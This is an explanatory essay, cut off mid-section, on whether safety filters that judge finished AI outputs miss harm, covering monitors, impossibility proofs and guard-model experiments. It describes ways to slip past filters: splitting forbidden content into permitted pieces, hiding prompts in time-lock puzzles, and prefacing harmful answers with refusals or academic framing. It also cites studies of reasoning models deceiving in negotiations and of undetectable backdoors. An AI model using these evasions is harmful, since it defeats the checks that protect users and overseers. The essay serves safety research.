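# Do safety filters on finished outputs miss harm that was settled earlier in generation?

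## What a safety filter sees, and three claims to test separately

Safety filters are programs that check what goes into or comes out of an AI system and block material that breaks the provider's rules. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes them as widespread in chat applications, where they are a backup for when the model's training to refuse fails. One common type is the output filter, a classifier that uses only the model's finished answer or image, not the request, to determine whether to block it.

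Researchers have raised two main objections to output filters. One is that filters react to how a text sounds or how a picture looks, and so miss harm in a neutral style. The other is that filters act late, when the model has been heading for a harmful result for some time. Both objections have led researchers to build monitors that read a model's reasoning, plans or internal computations. But the objections are separate, and it is easy to confuse evidence for one with evidence for the other.

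### How the output comes about, and where a monitor can read

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model computes a probability, p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The system draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model writes the early words of an answer before the later ones exist, and the same opening can lead to different endings.

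While processing text, the network also computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that can read these activations at any token. A streaming monitor scores the answer repeatedly as the network generates it.

Reasoning models write a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought) before the answer. They generate both token by token, so a monitor can read the trace before the answer begins. Agents also take actions. In the usual sequence, as François and colleagues describe it, the user makes a request, and the model works out what the user wants, plans the steps, and calls tools such as a web browser until it reaches the goal. A filter on a single action checks one step, while a plan monitor evaluates the intended or accumulated steps together.

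Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise. At each denoising step, the model estimates the noise and removes some of it, guided by the user's text. Many generators do this on a latent, a compressed representation of the image, and convert it to pixels only at the end. A monitor can read the partly denoised latent between steps, though early on it holds little that a person would recognise.

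| Monitor | What it reads | When it can first act |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The request alone | Before generation |
| Probe | Activations | While the model processes the request, or at any later token |
| Trace monitor | The reasoning trace, often with the request | Before the answer begins |
| Plan monitor | An agent's intended or accumulated steps | Before the next action |
| Streaming monitor | The answer so far, often with the request | During the answer |
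| Latent monitor | A partly denoised image | Between denoising steps |
| Output filter | The finished answer or image alone | After generation |
| Exchange classifier | The answer with the request that led to it | Usually after generation |

A guard model, a language model trained to label requests or answers as harmful or harmless, can be used in several of these places. Some AI companies already run exchange classifiers in their products.

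### The filter as a function

Let y be the finished answer. The filter computes a score s_c(y) between 0 and 1 for each category of harm c, takes the highest, and compares it with a threshold θ:

h(y) = max_c s_c(y); block if h(y) ≥ θ.

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) uses this maximum to summarise the 13 category scores from OpenAI's moderation service. Suppose an answer scores 0.64 for illicit advice, 0.07 for violence, 0.02 for hate and zero elsewhere. Then h(y) is 0.64, and the filter blocks the answer at θ = 0.5 but passes it at θ = 0.7. The maximum is used because averaging the 13 scores would give about 0.06 and hide the problem.

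Safety filters differ between products. Google's *Safety settings* page for developers describes a separate threshold for each category, and the filter blocks content based on the probability that it is unsafe, regardless of severity. The adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, but protections against core harms such as child endangerment stay on. OpenAI returns separate results for the input and output. When an application streams the answer to the user, the scores arrive only after the full text has been generated. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject, and advises developers to treat scores as signals, not automatic blocking decisions.

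A streaming monitor judges a prefix of the output instead of the finished output y. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) scores each new token based on the request and everything written so far, and stops the answer when k tokens have crossed the threshold. A larger k means fewer false alarms but later stops. *SentGuard* (2026) checks whole sentences instead, on the grounds that fragments of meaning make token-level decisions unstable. *Kelp* (2025) uses the generating model's internal representations, which avoids running a second large model.

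### Three claims

The first objection, the surface claim, is that output filters respond to features of wording, tone or visual style that can change while the harmful content stays the same. Saglam and Kalogerias point out that a polite answer free of profanity can still contain detailed instructions for a crime. Whether filters miss such answers needs to be tested, since a good classifier might recognise the instructions.

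The second is a timing claim, that harm is settled before the output is finished. The case for new monitors also depends on a third claim, the monitoring claim, that monitors of earlier states detect more harm than output filters do at the same false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged). Any of the three can be true while the other two are false.

Suppose a model writes a polite page of car-repair advice and, through an unlucky random draw near the end, adds a step that leaves the brakes unsafe. A filter tuned to violent or abusive words passes the page, as the surface claim predicts. But the harm wasn't settled earlier, because nearly all continuations of the first nine-tenths of the page were harmless, so a monitor running earlier in generation would have found nothing.

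Suppose a model agrees in its first sentence to write a threatening letter, and 99 of 100 continuations from that point are threatening letters. The timing claim holds, but the finished letter is clearly a threat however it is worded, so the output filter catches it every time. An earlier monitor would flag it a few seconds sooner but wouldn't catch anything more.

The monitoring claim can hold on its own. Suppose an agent is filling in a payment form and, until the last field, could still send the money to either a supplier or a thief. Just before filling in that field, it writes itself a note naming the account's owner. The completed form contains an ordinary account number, so even a filter that understands meaning perfectly finds nothing wrong. A monitor that reads the note catches the theft, even though the harm wasn't settled until the end.

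### The rival explanation: missing context

In the payment example, the trace monitor works better because it has more information, and when it runs hardly matters. That suggests another explanation for why filters fail, which is that they lack context. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), mainly about models' refusals. They observe that a phishing email is just an email, and that the malicious part is the web page or attachment behind it, which the model never receives. A system without that context will let some misuse through and also refuse innocent requests. They allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

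The argument also applies to output filters, because h takes only y as input. If the same y is harmful in one exchange and harmless in another, any function of y alone will misclassify it in one of them, however well it captures the meaning of y. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) extends the point to systems that also read the request. These systems infer the user's purpose from text the user supplies, and the user can lie. The paper proposes verified credentials, such as membership of a research institution, as context that is harder to fake.

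Context affects people's safety judgments. In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) gave people the same queries in different formally described contexts and found that the effect was statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

However, a classifier may not use the context it is given. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 language models as safety judges. Explanations of recent slang and events raised the judges' F1, an accuracy measure defined below, by 0.06 on average. On a multilingual set, where most judges probably knew the terms already, explanations brought no consistent benefit. When the researchers changed the definition of unsafe content, the judges mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training. These tests concern the meaning of words and the wording of policies more than a user's purpose, so they don't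 rule out the missing-context explanation, but they make it less likely that adding the request would fully solve the problem.

Output filters may miss harm because they lack context, and this rival explanation affects how to read almost every comparison between early and late monitors. Li and colleagues' streaming monitor reads the request, and so does the streaming guardrail that *FreoStream* (2026) defines. Comparing either with an output filter changes both when the monitor reads and what information it has. A fair comparison would use an exchange classifier, which reads the same request with the finished answer. If the classifier does as well as the early monitor, the output filter did worse because it couldn't see the request.

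### When harm is settled

Testing the timing claim requires a measurable definition of when harm is settled. Suppose we stop generation at point t, keep the text so far, and have the model complete it many times. Let q(t) be the share of completions that are harmful. Harm is settled at the first point after which q(t) stays close to 1.

In an invented case, a user asks for help with a letter about money to an elderly relative. A reasoning model writes a ten-sentence trace and then the answer. A researcher samples 100 completions at each of seven points.

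| Point t | Harmful completions out of 100 | q(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trace | 12 | 0.12 |
| Trace, sentence 3 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Trace, sentence 6 | 95 | 0.95 |
| Trace, sentence 8 | 64 | 0.64 |
| End of trace | 97 | 0.97 |
| One quarter of the answer | 98 | 0.98 |
| Three quarters of the answer | 99 | 0.99 |

At sentence 6, the trace turns to deceiving the relative. At sentence 8, it becomes less definite about this and q(t) drops, so the harm was not yet settled. If "close to 1" means at least 0.95, the harm is settled by the end of the trace, before the answer begins. The result depends on the cut-off, how randomly the model samples tokens, and who judges which completions are harmful. For images, the researcher would stop at a denoising step and finish generating the image with fresh random noise.

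Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, made this kind of measurement for deception. They placed four reasoning models in five situations where deceiving someone is advantageous, including a card game, a used-car sale and a salary negotiation, and sampled 50 completions from each sentence prefix they examined. They looked for sentences that raised the share of deceptive completions by more than 0.3. With 50 samples, that is about three standard errors in the worst case, so chance rarely produces such a jump. Depending on the model, between 16.0% and 58.2% of deceptive traces contained such a sentence, and on average the first came 57% to 67% of the way through the trace.

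This supports the idea of a turning point inside the reasoning, but less strongly than it may seem. A rise from 0.2 to 0.55 counts as a jump, yet it leaves the outcome uncertain. In three of the four models, most deceptive traces had no jump. The researchers also kept only situations in which a model sometimes deceived and sometimes did not, which excludes every case where the situation alone determined whether it deceived. Some labels are also crude. In a maze game, for example, any advice off the shortest route counts as deceptive.

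The measurement needs a starting value, q(0), for the request alone. If q(0) is already 0.97, the request settled the harm and the trace changed little. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) makes the related criticism that studies that resample reasoning traces lack a comparison with starting afresh on the same total token budget. Once that comparison was added, most apparent turning points in problem-solving traces proved to be artefacts of the budget.

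Early detection is also weaker evidence for the timing claim than it looks. Li and colleagues' monitor matched the performance of classifiers of complete answers after processing an average of 18% of the tokens. But harmful words are spread roughly evenly through the harmful answers in their data, so the first fifth usually contains some. The monitor may therefore be detecting harm soon after it appears in the text, without predicting later harm.

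The value of q(t) also limits how well any early monitor can predict harm. Where q(t) is 0.5, half of the completions will be harmless, and no monitor can tell from the prefix which kind will follow. Probing the network's activations doesn't help, because the network computes them from the prefix, before the remaining random draws.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold θ tends to raise both. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. When Merrill and Srivastava tried to predict deceptive turning points in a situation left out of training, word counts reached an AUROC of at most 0.544, and raw activations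 reached 0.645 to 0.714. The activations carry information that word counts lack, but far too little to act on alone.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are high.

A filter's precision depends heavily on how rare harm is. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful. A filter with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate correctly flags 90 of them, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. About one flag in twelve is correct, and F1 is 0.15. On a benchmark with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless cases, the same filter would correctly flag 900 cases and wrongly flag one, for an F1 of 0.95.

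This arithmetic has long been familiar in computer security. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits it to Axelsson's work on intrusion detection, and cites measurements from a security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. AI monitors have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879. With attacks making up 2% of cases and the threshold set to catch about 80% of them, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Precision also depended on which harmless cases were used, at 0.117 with ordinary ones and 0.039 with difficult ones.

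For this reason, the monitoring claim specifies an equal false-positive rate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends setting the threshold on harmless traffic alone, based on how many flags human reviewers can handle. This keeps the false-positive rate fixed no matter how rare misuse is. For streaming monitors, the rate has to be measured per answer rather than per check. A monitor that checks an answer 50 times, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each check, would wrongly stop almost 5% of harmless answers if the checks were independent.

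Even when methods are compared on equal terms, which one does better can depend on the task. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a probe with its threshold at the 5% validation setting reduced the estimated rate of successful attacks that went unflagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. But classifiers built on language models did better than the probe on isolated harmful requests at low false-positive rates.

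## What theory proves about filtering finished text

Two groups of researchers have proved that certain filters must fail no matter how well they are trained. The filter lacks information in one proof and computing time in the other. This difference affects whether a monitor inside the model would do better.

### Judging what a program does

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines a filter as a function on strings of text. The provider chooses a set of permitted strings. If the model's output is in that set, the user gets it unchanged. Otherwise, the user gets a permitted replacement, such as a refusal. A rule is syntactic if it concerns the string itself, like a list of banned words, and semantic if it concerns what the string means or does.

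When the output is a computer program, a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 limits how well semantic rules can be enforced. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do rather than how their code looks and some programs have it while others don't.

No filter can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it would delete a user's files. For any program Q, one can write a new program that runs Q in isolation and then deletes a file if Q finishes. A perfect filter for file deletion would therefore reveal whether Q ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine that for every program.

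Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real products, because their outputs have limited length and the computers they run on have limited memory. The theorem also doesn't rule out useful filters, since virus scanners face the same limit and people still find them worth running.

### Rewriting that the user can undo

Glukhov and colleagues' main theorem holds for outputs of limited length. Let g be a rewriting of text that the user knows how to undo. The theorem assumes a requirement they call invariance, which says that a filter that forbids x must also forbid g(x), because the user can recover x from g(x). The proof also assumes that the model can apply g to its own output when the user asks.

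Suppose a quiz app hides a prize in one of four boxes, and its filter must stop the chatbot from revealing that the prize is in the red one. The filter blocks "red" and passes "blue", "green" and "yellow". But if the player and the chatbot have agreed to swap "red" and "blue", then "blue" gives away the prize, and invariance requires the filter to block it. They could equally have agreed to swap "red" with "green" or "yellow". The filter receives only the chatbot's reply, which doesn't show whether they agreed on a swap or which one, so it has to block all four words.

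The general proof uses the same step. Let Σⁿ be the set of all strings of at most n tokens, and suppose the set P of permitted strings is neither empty nor all of Σⁿ. Then there is a permitted string a and a forbidden string b. Swapping a and b, while leaving every other string unchanged, is a reversible rewriting. When the filter sees a, the model may have started from b and applied the swap. If the user knows the swap, invariance makes a forbidden, which contradicts a being in P. So P must be empty or all of Σⁿ, which means the filter must block every output or none.

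The proof assumes that the filter must block a string whenever the user may know the swap, so a one-in-a-billion chance of a secret agreement counts the same as a certainty. A provider who can accept some risk doesn't have to choose between blocking everything and blocking nothing.

The swap also requires someone to know both strings in advance. A user who wants a text they have never seen needs a general-purpose cipher, and ciphers usually produce gibberish, which a filter could block. Glukhov and colleagues describe a strict filter that permits only pre-approved templates with blanks for the details. An encrypted text would almost never match a template, but the restriction would make the model much less useful.

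The theorem also applies only to filters that read the output alone. An exchange classifier reads the request too, so it can detect the rewriting if the request spells it out. Glukhov and colleagues state that their strict result doesn't cover filters that combine the request and the output.

### Combining permitted pieces

Another of their arguments also applies to syntactic filters. A forbidden text w can often be written as w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where each piece eᵢ is permitted and S is the structure that joins them. The user asks for each piece in a separate conversation, then joins them.

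Suppose a family's assistant must not tell Maya about her surprise party. In separate replies, it might tell her that the garden is booked on Saturday, that her brother's flight lands that morning, and that a bakery is delivering a large cake. Each reply is harmless by itself, so a filter that checks them one at a time would allow all three, but Maya can combine them and work out that there is a party.

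Even if the filter permits only two answers, "yes" and "no", three answers are enough to identify one box out of eight. In general, an answer chosen from k permitted ones carries at most log₂ k bits, so conveying B bits takes at least B / log₂ k exchanges. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that an output filter can rule out this kind of leak only by permitting a single answer.

With two permitted answers, though, a page of 2,000 characters at 8 bits each would take 16,000 exchanges. The model would have to answer every question correctly, and no input filter could block any of them. The user must also know how the pieces fit together, and if the pieces are single letters, the user must already know the whole text. A provider that keeps records across conversations might well notice 16,000 odd questions, and Glukhov and colleagues recommend user monitoring and access controls from computer security.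 The argument is more worrying when a few large pieces are enough, as when an agent splits a task into steps.

### Hiding a message behind computing time

The swapping proof works only if the user and the model share a secret. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) removes that condition. In its main theorem, the filter could in principle compute everything it needs from public information, but it doesn't have enough time.

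The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. In the version that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed in 1996, the maker multiplies two secret primes, p and q, to get n, and picks a number r. The solution is

r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

which means squaring r, squaring the result, and so on t times, keeping only the remainder on division by n.

If r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, squaring r ten times modulo n gives 16. The ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can use Euler's theorem to replace that exponent with its remainder on division by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and t in the billions, the puzzle's maker, who knows the factors, still finishes almost at once, while everyone else has to do billions of squarings in sequence. Cryptographers believe that using many computers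 in parallel doesn't help much.

Ball and colleagues then hide the puzzle in ordinary text. Suppose a model is equally likely to open a letter with "Hello" or "Hi". One bit of an encrypted message can make that choice instead. Because the encrypted bits look random, both openings remain equally likely, but a reader who knows the model's probabilities can recover the bit. Most word choices aren't evenly split, so much of the technical work goes into carrying leftover randomness from one token to the next so that none is lost. A long enough text can hold both a puzzle and a message that only the puzzle's solution unlocks. Since the text looks normal, a filter that blocks gibberish would not stop it.

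For input filters, the theorem starts from any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts. There is then a model M′, and a way of making disguised prompts, with three properties:

- M′ responds to a disguised prompt as the original model would respond to the harmful prompt hidden inside it.
- M′ behaves like the original model on almost all ordinary prompts.
- No filter that runs much faster than M′ can tell disguised prompts from ordinary ones much better than by guessing.

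"Much faster" here means that if the model can spend about t steps, the filter is limited to fewer than about t^ε steps, where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the proof doesn't specify. If ε were 0.5, a model with 10¹² steps would defeat filters with fewer than about a million. The theorem doesn't cover a filter with half the model's computing time. Ball and colleagues point out that guard models are usually much smaller than the models they check, but the theorem doesn't show whether a guard model a hundred times smaller is small enough to fail.

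In the theorem about outputs, the filter is an exchange classifier, which reads both the prompt and the answer, and it may run for longer than the model does. A separate function, H, measures how harmful an answer is in the world, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it. A malicious model writes answers that look like a harmless model's but contain a message locked inside a puzzle. H solves the puzzle and scores the message. The filter fails because it has less computing time than is available in the world where the answer takes effect.

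Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem matters only when harm is hard to assess. Their example is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. The theorem doesn't cover a threatening letter, because a filter can detect the threat as easily as the recipient can.

The paper's five theorems rest on different assumptions. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, which is the usual theoretical standard for feasible computation.

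| What the filter does | What attacker and model share | Assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the prompt | Nothing secret | Repeated squaring has no shortcut without the factors of n | Those much faster than the model |
| Reads the prompt | A secret key | One-way functions exist | All that run in polynomial time |
| Reads the prompt | A public key, which the filter also has | Public-key encryption exists | All that run in polynomial time |
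| Reads the prompt and answer | Nothing secret | Repeated squaring, as above | Those too slow to solve the puzzle, even if they outrun the model |
| Rewrites the prompt | A secret key | A hidden watermark can survive the rewriting | All that run in polynomial time |

Ball and colleagues conclude from these results that no filter outside a model can guarantee safety if it can only query the model without seeing its architecture and weights. They also express this as the claim that intelligence can't be separated from judgment. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), the later conference version, adds that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability, and that government auditors should have access to weights.

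Ball and colleagues use this argument against a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to have a cautious AI without goals of its own check more agentic systems. The input theorem would apply to a checker weaker than the system it checks. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would still use the untrusted system if the checker is equally capable. One reply is that checking work often takes less effort than producing it, though the theorems concern cases built to make checking hard.

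### Whether the 2026 results in cryptography matter

These proofs depend on cryptographic assumptions, some of which came into doubt in 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but didn't name the algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

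RSA encryption relies on the same kind of number n as the time-lock puzzle. If the weakness is a fast way to factor n, anyone could use the puzzle-maker's shortcut, and so could a filter. The proofs of the first and fourth theorems in the table would then fail as written. But a weakness in RSA need not be a way to factor n, and the two companies have withheld their methods.

There may be a replacement for repeated squaring. Other researchers have built time-lock puzzles from Learning With Errors, a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers hope will resist quantum computers. In 2025 Ball and colleagues left open whether their main proof would work with any time-lock puzzle. In the 2026 version, they describe the necessary conversion as easy if one-way functions exist, but their construction still uses repeated squaring.

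On 30 November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on lattices. Goldwasser (2026), a co-author of the filter theorems, explains in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the attack concerns certain structured lattices and would take astronomical resources. It doesn't weaken systems based on unstructured lattices, which the standard form of Learning With Errors uses.

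The assumption that one-way functions exist looks safer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, but only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. The shared-key theorem also doesn't depend on AES in particular. A proof that P = NP, meaning that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, would rule out one-way functions, but the question remains open. Even with such a proof, the effect on cryptography would depend on how efficiently anyone could solve the problems, as Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) points out.

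None of this affects Rice's theorem or the swapping proof, which use no cryptography. It also doesn't affect one of Ball and colleagues' results, which needs no cryptographic assumption. If the attacker and the model share a random key of the same length as the hidden prompt, they can disguise that one prompt from every possible filter.

### How much the theorems say about real filters

These are all worst-case results, so they don't establish how often a filter misses harmful answers. Every theorem here would hold whether the filter missed one harmful answer in a billion or half of them.

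Ball and colleagues' theorems also concern models built for the proofs. The M′ in the input proof checks each prompt for a hidden puzzle, spends a long time solving it and then obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues accept that this is contrived, but reply that a filter imposed from outside has to work for every model, so a single counterexample rules out a guarantee. They also point to cryptography, where weaknesses that looked artificial have later led to real attacks. In 2016, for instance, thieves stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed a theoretical edge case.

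Some evidence supports a looser version of the idea. In Ball and colleagues' small experiments, encoding harmful prompts raised the share that got past the guard model Llama Guard from 34% to 66–88%. But these simple codes aren't time-lock puzzles, and a somewhat better guard model could learn to decode them.

The theorems offer little support for the surface claim, which is about text that any careful reader would recognise as harmful. The proofs use disguises that hide a text's meaning from every reader who lacks the key or the time to decode it.

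### Missing information and missing computation

In the 2026 version of their paper, Ball and colleagues compare their results with those of Glukhov and colleagues. In the swapping proof, the output is equally consistent with a harmless message and a forbidden one, so the filter lacks the information to tell them apart, however much computing power it has. In the time-lock proof, the filter has all the information but too little computing power, so a filter that ran for long enough would succeed. The filter in the public-key theorem is also limited by computing power, because the public key determines the secret key and an unlimited computer could find it.

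An ordinary output filter lacks information because it sees neither the request nor the reasoning trace. Suppose the answer "Yes, the second one" follows a harmful request in 3 cases out of 10. The filter sees the same text in all ten cases, so it must either miss the three harmful ones or block the seven harmless ones, and a larger filter would do no better.

A probe's advantage is different. An ordinary language model computes its activations from its weights and the tokens it has processed. Ball and colleagues define a language model as a deterministic algorithm, which computes the same probabilities whenever the prompt and the tokens so far are the same. Write W for the weights, T for all the tokens processed, including any hidden reasoning, and a for the activations. Apart from small rounding differences between machines, a is a function of W and T, so

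P(harm | W, T, a) = P(harm | W, T).

A probe therefore provides no information that a reader with unlimited computation, the weights and the full text couldn't work out, since that reader could rerun the model over the text and get the same activations. The probe saves computation because the model has already produced those activations. A filter without the weights may still lack information, even if it reads every token. For example, Glukhov and colleagues mention that a model might have memorised a secret key during training.

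The saved computation could be what a filter needs to get around the time-lock proof. To act on a disguised prompt, M′ first has to solve the puzzle and recover the harmful prompt. A fast filter outside the model can't do that much computation, but a fast monitor of the model's internal states might be able to read the prompt once M′ has recovered it. Ball and colleagues' theorems neither rule this out nor prove that it works. The model might represent the recovered prompt in a form that no small probe can read. Glukhov and colleagues also leave internal monitors out of their analysis, and they doubt that anyone could easily guarantee that such monitors are reliable.

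Access to a model's internals may not reveal a backdoor, a hidden way to trigger unauthorised behaviour. The Institute for Advanced Study's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes how Goldwasser and three colleagues asked whether a backdoor could ever be completely undetectable. According to SoS-VO's summary of the same article, they found ways to plant backdoors whose invisibility is as well guaranteed as the security of modern encryption, though the work focuses on relatively simple models. A backdoor hidden that well in a large language model could pass an inspection before release. When someone triggers it, however, it might still leave a trace in the activations, which a probe would be reading at that point.

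## Experiments that change the wording and keep the harm

The proofs provide little evidence about the surface claim, but experiments can test it directly. Researchers change the phrasing or framing of a harmful answer, keep the harmful content, and run a classifier on both versions.

Write f(x, y) for the verdict on an answer y to a request x, and T for the change of wording. The researchers count the answers for which

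f(x, y) = harmful and f(x, T(y)) = harmless.

If T preserves the content, each of these cases is a mistake caused by the wording. Most of the classifiers in these experiments are exchange classifiers, which also read the request. Since x is the same both times, missing context doesn't explain the changed verdict.

These counts can't show whether the harm was settled early in generation. The researchers edit finished answers, so the result would be the same whether the harmful part was inevitable from the first word or became so only near the end.

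### A refusal in front of a harmful answer

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested nine guard models on 282 harmful answers from the WildGuardTest collection. They inserted one short sentence into each answer and changed nothing else. Three of the sentences were polite refusals typical of chatbots. The other three were controls: one announced the requested information, one remarked that the topic involved safety, and one named the capital of France.

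The main measure is the share of all harmful answers for which at least one of the three refusals changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. Answers that the guard had missed from the start don't count. The table gives the results for sentences placed at the beginning of the answer.

| Guard model | Caught before editing | Newly missed with a refusal | Newly missed with a control |
|---|---|---|---|
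| WildGuard-7B | 67.38% | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 74.11% | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.18% | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 75.53% | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 76.60% | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.41% | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 81.21% | 6.03% | 3.90% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.28% | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.89% | 4.93% | 3.55% |

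WildGuard-7B flagged only about 30% of the harmful answers whichever refusal came first, less than half as many as it flagged without one. The control sentences changed almost nothing, so the effect comes from the refusal and not just from adding a sentence. One of the three refusals, which began with an apology, produced the full 37.72% on its own. The apology alone produced 7.12%, and an apology with an unfinished refusal produced 16.01%.

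The sentence's position also mattered, but its effect varied by guard. On a second test set of 394 harmful answers, a refusal at the end made WildGuard newly miss 59.39% and Llama Guard 3 1B 39.09%. In the three model families with two sizes, the smaller guard's rate of new misses was 6 to 7.5 percentage points higher on average, although the larger guard did worse in a few settings.

The guards may have changed some verdicts from harmful to harmless because they classified the answer as a refusal, but that doesn't explain every change. Feng and colleagues could check this because five of the guards also output a separate label for whether an answer is a refusal. When a refusal sentence changed WildGuard's verdict on harm, the refusal label also changed 61.6% of the time. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the figure was 18.6%.

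### Training data in which refusals are always harmless

The likely cause is in the training data. WildGuard's training set contains 21,286 answers to harmful requests. All 10,651 refusals among them are labelled "harmless", and 8,341 of the other 10,635 answers are labelled "harmful". A rule that labelled every refusal harmless and every other answer harmful would therefore get 89% of these labels right without considering what the answers contain. In GuardReasoner's training set, where 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful, the same rule would get 93% right.

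A guard can thus classify many of these examples correctly by recognising refusals. The data include few or no answers that refuse and then help anyway. Feng and colleagues link the imbalance to developers often taking harmless answers from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful ones from models without that training.

The two Nemotron guards were trained on a dataset called Aegis 2.0 or a derivative of it. The developers of Aegis 2.0 added 5,200 synthetic safe answers, many of which offer other help, explain the danger or redirect the conversation. Harmless answers in this dataset are more varied, and the two guards were hardly more sensitive to refusals than to the control sentences.

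This is a correlation across a few guards, which also differ in their underlying models and training methods. A stronger test would train the same guard on both kinds of data. Llama Guard 3 1B also did worse than GuardReasoner-8B, but its training data are not public, so outsiders can't check whether they have the same imbalance.

The counts also suggest that answers combining a refusal with real harm are uncommon, so a guard with this weakness might do well on ordinary traffic but fail badly against a user who has learned what kind of answer gets past it.

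### Switching off part of the guard

Feng and colleagues repaired seven of the guards without retraining them, leaving out the two Nemotron models because they had little to repair. The method finds the parts of the network that produce the mistake and switches them off. These parts can be attention heads, which carry information between tokens, or neurons in the layers between the attention layers. Each head and neuron has a gate, set to 1 to keep it or 0 to remove it.

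Call the set of gates M. The method runs the guard twice, once with only the kept components and once with only the removed ones (1 − M), and adjusts the gates to minimise

L = 10 · L_correct(M) + L_shortcut(1 − M) + 10 · L_size.

The first term is small when the kept components still give the guard's normal verdicts. The second is small when the removed components, on their own, reproduce the mistakes that refusals cause. The third grows with the number of components removed. For most guards, the researchers used 150 ordinary answers and 300 cases in which a refusal had changed the verdict. They kept the guard's weights fixed during the search, then set the removed components' weights to zero.

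The average share of newly missed answers fell from 16.39% to 3.44% on WildGuardTest and from 20.35% to 4.14% on the second test set. WildGuard's rate fell from 37.72% to 2.85%, with the loss of 8.6% of its components. The search used only refusals at the start of answers, but failures from refusals at the end also fell, from 12.17% to 2.82% on average. The repaired guards still recognised genuine refusals about as well as before.

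The repair was less complete than these averages suggest. GuardReasoner-1B still newly missed 11.70%. The tests also used the same three refusal sentences as the search, so they don't show how the repaired guards handle other phrasings. Some guards also began flagging more answers overall, including harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 1B caught 77% of unedited harmful answers after the repair, up from 64%, but its F1 fell slightly. Together, these figures imply that its false-positive rate about doubled, from roughly 6% to 12%. WildGuard's implied rate rose only from about 2% to 3%, far too little to explain its improvement.

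### Other framings, and classifiers that resist them

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) wrote nine fixed pieces of text to frame an answer, such as disclaimers, ethical reflections and false academic settings. They added these before or after 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals, and confirmed with a byte-by-byte comparison that the original answers were unchanged. Eight automatic judges scored the results: a keyword matcher, general chat models with written grading instructions, and two guard models.

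Language models can give different verdicts on identical input, so Zhou and colleagues also measured how often most of the judges disagreed with themselves. GPT-4o-mini did so on 0.5% of the unedited answers. When a short refusal and a hypothetical framing came before the harmful text, it reversed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts, or 58 of 291. Llama Guard 4 reversed 12.3% when a preface presented the answer as course material. (These percentages leave out answers that the judge had already missed. Counted the same way, WildGuard's loss in the refusal experiment would be 56%.)

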